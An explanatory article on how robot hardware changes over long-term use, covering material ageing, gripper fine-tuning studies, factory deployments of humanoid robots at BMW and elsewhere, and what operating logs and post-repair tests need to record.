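Soft materials can change quickly enough to study in a laboratory. In *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection*, Chin, Majidi and Gupta (2024) used a foam arm to push an object by repeating a fixed motion without feedback. Sunlight aged the foam until the same motion no longer completed the task.

Changes in a robot's hidden parameters can be trends, such as material degradation or the slow stretching of a polymer; events, such as damage, a repair or switching the power off and on; or cycles, such as changes between day and night.

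Soft materials also have hysteresis, which means their shape depends on how they moved recently. A policy can often allow for hysteresis if its input includes the last few movements. Ageing is harder to handle because the same recent movements can produce a different shape a month later.

Chin and colleagues built a machine to collect long-term data. Its three flexible fingers, each driven by two motors, turn a knob. The machine learned by trial and error on the real hardware, and each finger sweep took about five seconds. It ran for 7.25 days, or 125,402 sweeps, with only two hours of cooling breaks, before a finger broke at a hinge and was quickly replaced.

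They also trained policies on urethane fingers and on much softer silicone ones, then tested each policy on both materials, with 10 trials per combination. Of the four combinations, the urethane policy did best on urethane and second best on silicone. The silicone policy did worst on silicone, the material it had trained on. The researchers suggest that silicone bends so much that the same motor position can leave the finger in many different shapes, which makes learning harder.

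A new part can therefore improve a robot's performance even if the policy has never encountered it. But ten trials per combination is a small sample. The week-long run also doesn't measure how much ageing harms a fixed policy, because the robot was learning throughout.

### Google's altered grippers

In *Never Stop Learning* (2020), Julian, Swanson and colleagues at Google tested how much data a robot needs to recover from a lasting change. They started with a policy that picks objects out of a bin using camera images. The policy had learned from 580,000 recorded grasps and 28,000 more during live training. It succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts on six difficult test objects.

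The researchers made each change more severe until performance dropped. For example, moving the gripper 5 cm sideways had no effect, so they moved it 10 cm. For each change, they collected up to 800 grasps with the original policy and continued training it on equal parts new grasps and old data. A hundred grasps took about an hour.

| Change | Before fine-tuning | After 25 grasps | After 100 grasps | After 800 grasps |
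|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moved 10 cm sideways | 43% | 73% | 60% | 98% |
| Gripper 1 cm longer, and narrower | 75% | 93% | 80% | 69% |
| Checkerboard under the objects | 50% | 67% | 71% | 90% |
| Very bright lamp | 32% | 23% | 52% | 63% |
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 46% | 65% | 66% |
| No change | 86% | 98% | 84% | 89% |

With the displaced gripper, eight hours of new data more than doubled the success rate. The 800 new grasps amounted to less than 0.2 per cent of the original training data. A network trained on the same grasps without the original policy's weights succeeded in only 37 per cent of attempts.

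The results for the longer gripper are much less clear. Julian and colleagues write that all the policies had improved substantially by 800 grasps, but this one's success rate fell from 75 to 69 per cent. In six tests with different amounts of data, its best result was 93 per cent after 25 grasps, but it reached only 51 per cent after 200. Even when nothing had changed, fine-tuning produced success rates between 78 and 98 per cent. A robot that has lost only 10 percentage points may therefore do no better after fine-tuning, especially with little data.

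Training for too long can also make the policy worse. With 400 grasps from the displaced gripper, the success rate rose until about 500,000 steps, then fell below the original policy's. An engineer could not tell when to stop from the recorded grasps alone, and would have to keep testing the policy on the robot.

The researchers also fine-tuned one policy through all five changes in turn. Each result was within 8 percentage points of the best result from adapting the original policy directly. But they tested each version only on its newest condition and left the effect on earlier ones for future work, so the experiment does not show whether a policy adapted to a displaced gripper still works after someone moves the gripper back.

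### Repeating the same test for two months

Repeatedly running the same policy on the same task can reveal changes in a machine. *AutoEval* (2025) describes inexpensive WidowX arms that test policies around the clock. Software judges whether each attempt succeeded, and a second policy puts the objects back. One station ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours and needed human help three times.

In a separate test, an arm repeated the same drawer task in nine blocks of 50 episodes over about 11 hours. Its scores varied by no more than about 10 per cent for the first seven blocks, then dropped after roughly eight hours. The researchers attribute the drop to overheated motors and now pause the arms for 20 minutes every six hours. They also report consistent results over two months of operation.

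Because the policy stayed the same, a lasting drop in its score had to come from the arm, the objects or the software that judged success. But the software repeats any episode in which a motor fails and leaves the failed attempt out of the success rate, so a motor could fail more often each week without changing the score. *AutoEval* reports the number of motor resets separately, which would reveal the problem.

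### Figure's robots at BMW

The most detailed account of long factory use comes from a manufacturer, Figure. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that Figure 02 humanoid robots spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. The robots had to place parts to within 5 mm and were supposed to complete a cycle of three parts in 84 seconds.

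The 11 months include a practice period. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a robot had worked only outside production hours until March 2025. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots took part. The total of 1,250 hours equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot.

Figure's targets were more than 99 per cent correctly loaded cycles per shift and zero interventions, meaning that nobody had to pause or reset the robot. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, or an average of 240 per shift. The accuracy target therefore allows up to two failed cycles in an average shift, but the robot would have to handle both without help to meet the intervention target. Figure does not report how often it met either target.

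The forearm failed most often. It had to fit three joints and their electronics into a small space and keep them cool. The company removed the moving cables and the circuit board that relayed signals to the wrist when it designed the next model, Figure 03. It also built tools for calibrating robots in the factory so that different robots would perform consistently.

Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) calls this one of the best-documented cases of sustained humanoid work. But outsiders can't tell whether the robots became less reliable as they aged, because they don't have the number of interventions or the date and cause of each failure. In 2026, Figure 03 started a different job at the plant, sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* gives no operating hours or failure counts.

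### Hours of success and months of use

Most other published records from 2026 cover much shorter periods. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports a company's claim that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If each task had the same independent chance of failure, that chance would be below about 0.13 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A robot at that limit would fail about three times per shift, or about 60 times in a month of 21 shifts.

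That calculation assumes the robot does not change. If its finger pads last 300 hours, an eight-hour test with new pads covers less than 3 per cent of their life and does not measure how the robot performs when they are nearly worn out. Xinhua notes that continuous operation places heavy demands on durability, heat management and component life.

Figure also ran a longer test in which three Figure 03 robots sorted packages for 200 hours. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that they processed 249,560 packages. According to Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, there were no failures, although the robots sometimes dropped or misplaced a package. The robots took turns working while the others charged, so each worked for about 67 hours if they shared the time equally. The test is good evidence that the robots can hand over work automatically, but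 each pair of hands had much less than 200 hours of wear.

The roboticist Ayanna Howard watched an earlier part of the livestream. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that she found the long run impressive but pointed out packages with the barcode facing the wrong way. A count of hardware failures does not include mistakes like these.

Uptime can also overstate how long a robot works without help. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) describes the HMND 01 robot moving containers autonomously for more than eight hours. Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* lists "uptime exceeding 8 hours" separately from more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous operation. A robot can be switched on and ready for eight hours even if people help it several times. HMND 01 succeeded in more than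 90 per cent of its attempts to pick up and place a container. At a success rate of exactly 90 per cent, a robot that made 60 successful moves an hour would also fail almost seven times an hour.

Research tests are often shorter still. *Habilis-β* (2026) counts how often a robot needs help during continuous runs that typically last one hour. Some companies have longer experience. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* reports that Toyota's Canadian factories ran a year-long pilot with three Digit robots and then agreed to use seven. The agreement suggests that Toyota found the robots useful, but it does not show how their performance changed over the year.

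### What an operating log must record

Operators can tell from a falling success rate that something is wrong, but not what to repair. *Physical AI* recommends that they record what the robot observed, the action it intended, the measured response, the hardware and software versions, any human intervention, and the verified outcome. To separate trends, events and cycles, they also need to log the time since the robot started, the motor temperatures, and the date of every repair and calibration. Each object and replaceable part needs its own identifier.

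These records help distinguish faults that look alike:

| Cause | Where failures appear | How they begin | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn finger pads | One robot, especially with smooth or heavy objects | Gradually | Measure the grip force at which a test object slips |
| Displaced camera | One robot, with misses in a consistent direction | Suddenly after a knock, or gradually | See if a fixed marker has moved in the image |
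| Stretched tendon | One finger of one robot | Gradually | Record the motor angle at which the finger reaches a stop |
| New object | Every robot, but only with that object | When the object arrives | Try a familiar object |

Suppose ten robots do equal amounts of work, and their average success rate falls from 99 to 96 per cent in the week that a new carton arrives. In the log, nine robots still succeed 99 per cent of the time with both old and new cartons, while the tenth succeeds only 69 per cent of the time with either. The tenth robot needs an inspection, and new demonstrations with the carton would not help.

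A robot must measure an outcome before logging it, because a command to close the gripper does not prove that the gripper holds anything. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that follows this rule while playing mahjong with people. After each movement, the robot uses touch and force to check whether the movement succeeded, and only then updates its record of the game. It completed 89.3 per cent of 122 games without human help.

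*Physical AI* warns that estimates based on the same faulty calibration may agree with each other and all be wrong. If a displaced camera guides the arm and also checks where the part landed, the log may record a success for a part that is 2 cm out of place. A switch or force sensor in the fixture would provide independent evidence.

### How retraining can hide a fault

Retraining can restore a robot's success rate while its hardware keeps deteriorating. Suppose a gripper holds a 1 kg object between two fingertips, each able to press with at most 18 N. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, each fingertip needs to press with 9.8 N. As the pads wear and the coefficient falls to 0.4 and then 0.3, the required force rises to 12.3 N and then 16.3 N.

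If engineers retrain the policy whenever objects start to slip, it learns to squeeze harder and the success rate recovers each time. Harder squeezing may also wear the pads faster. Once the friction coefficient falls below about 0.27, the gripper can't press hard enough, and more training won't help. An operator who tracked only the success rate would have little warning, even though grip force would have risen by two-thirds.

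After the pads are replaced, the retrained policy still presses with more than 16 N, although 9.8 N would now be enough, and it may crush a soft carton. The operator has to restore the earlier policy or train the current one again.

Retraining can hide a fault. Julian and colleagues deliberately moved a Google robot's gripper 10 cm out of place, and fine-tuning raised the success rate to 98 per cent. In a factory, the same displacement would probably mean that a mount had failed, but nobody could tell that from the success rate after retraining.

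*Physical AI* therefore recommends repairing a loose camera mount and recalibrating the camera. It reserves new demonstrations or policy changes for problems such as a new type of bottle cap that the robot sees correctly but repeatedly fails to open. Adapting the policy to wear can still make sense when a spare part is weeks away and the robot can work safely. The operator should then link the adapted policy to the worn part's serial number and withdraw it when a technician replaces the part.

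### Testing after a repair or update

After a repair, an operator has to test the policy with the hardware it will use. *Physical AI* treats the policy's weights, image processing, command scaling, controller settings, firmware and hardware version as one configuration. Each robot also needs its own calibration, because two cameras of the same model may sit at slightly different angles.

For a software update across a fleet, it recommends supervised trials on a few robots while the others keep running the old version. The trials should include repeated cycles with warm motors, and the operator should report results separately for each hardware version. Suppose 90 robots with an old gripper improve from 95 to 98 per cent success, while 10 with a new gripper fall from 95 to 80 per cent. The fleet average rises to 96.2 per cent, which hides the decline in the robots with the new gripper.

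A few successful attempts are weak evidence that a robot is reliable. *Physical AI* points out that after 20 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show at the same confidence that a robot succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, an operator needs 299 successes in a row. At BMW's target of 84 seconds per cycle, that takes about seven hours.

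Few factories will want to stop production for that long after changing a finger pad. A technician can first check the new part, for example by measuring the pad's thickness and the force at which a test object slips. The robot can then return to work under supervision, and its first full shift can serve as the test.
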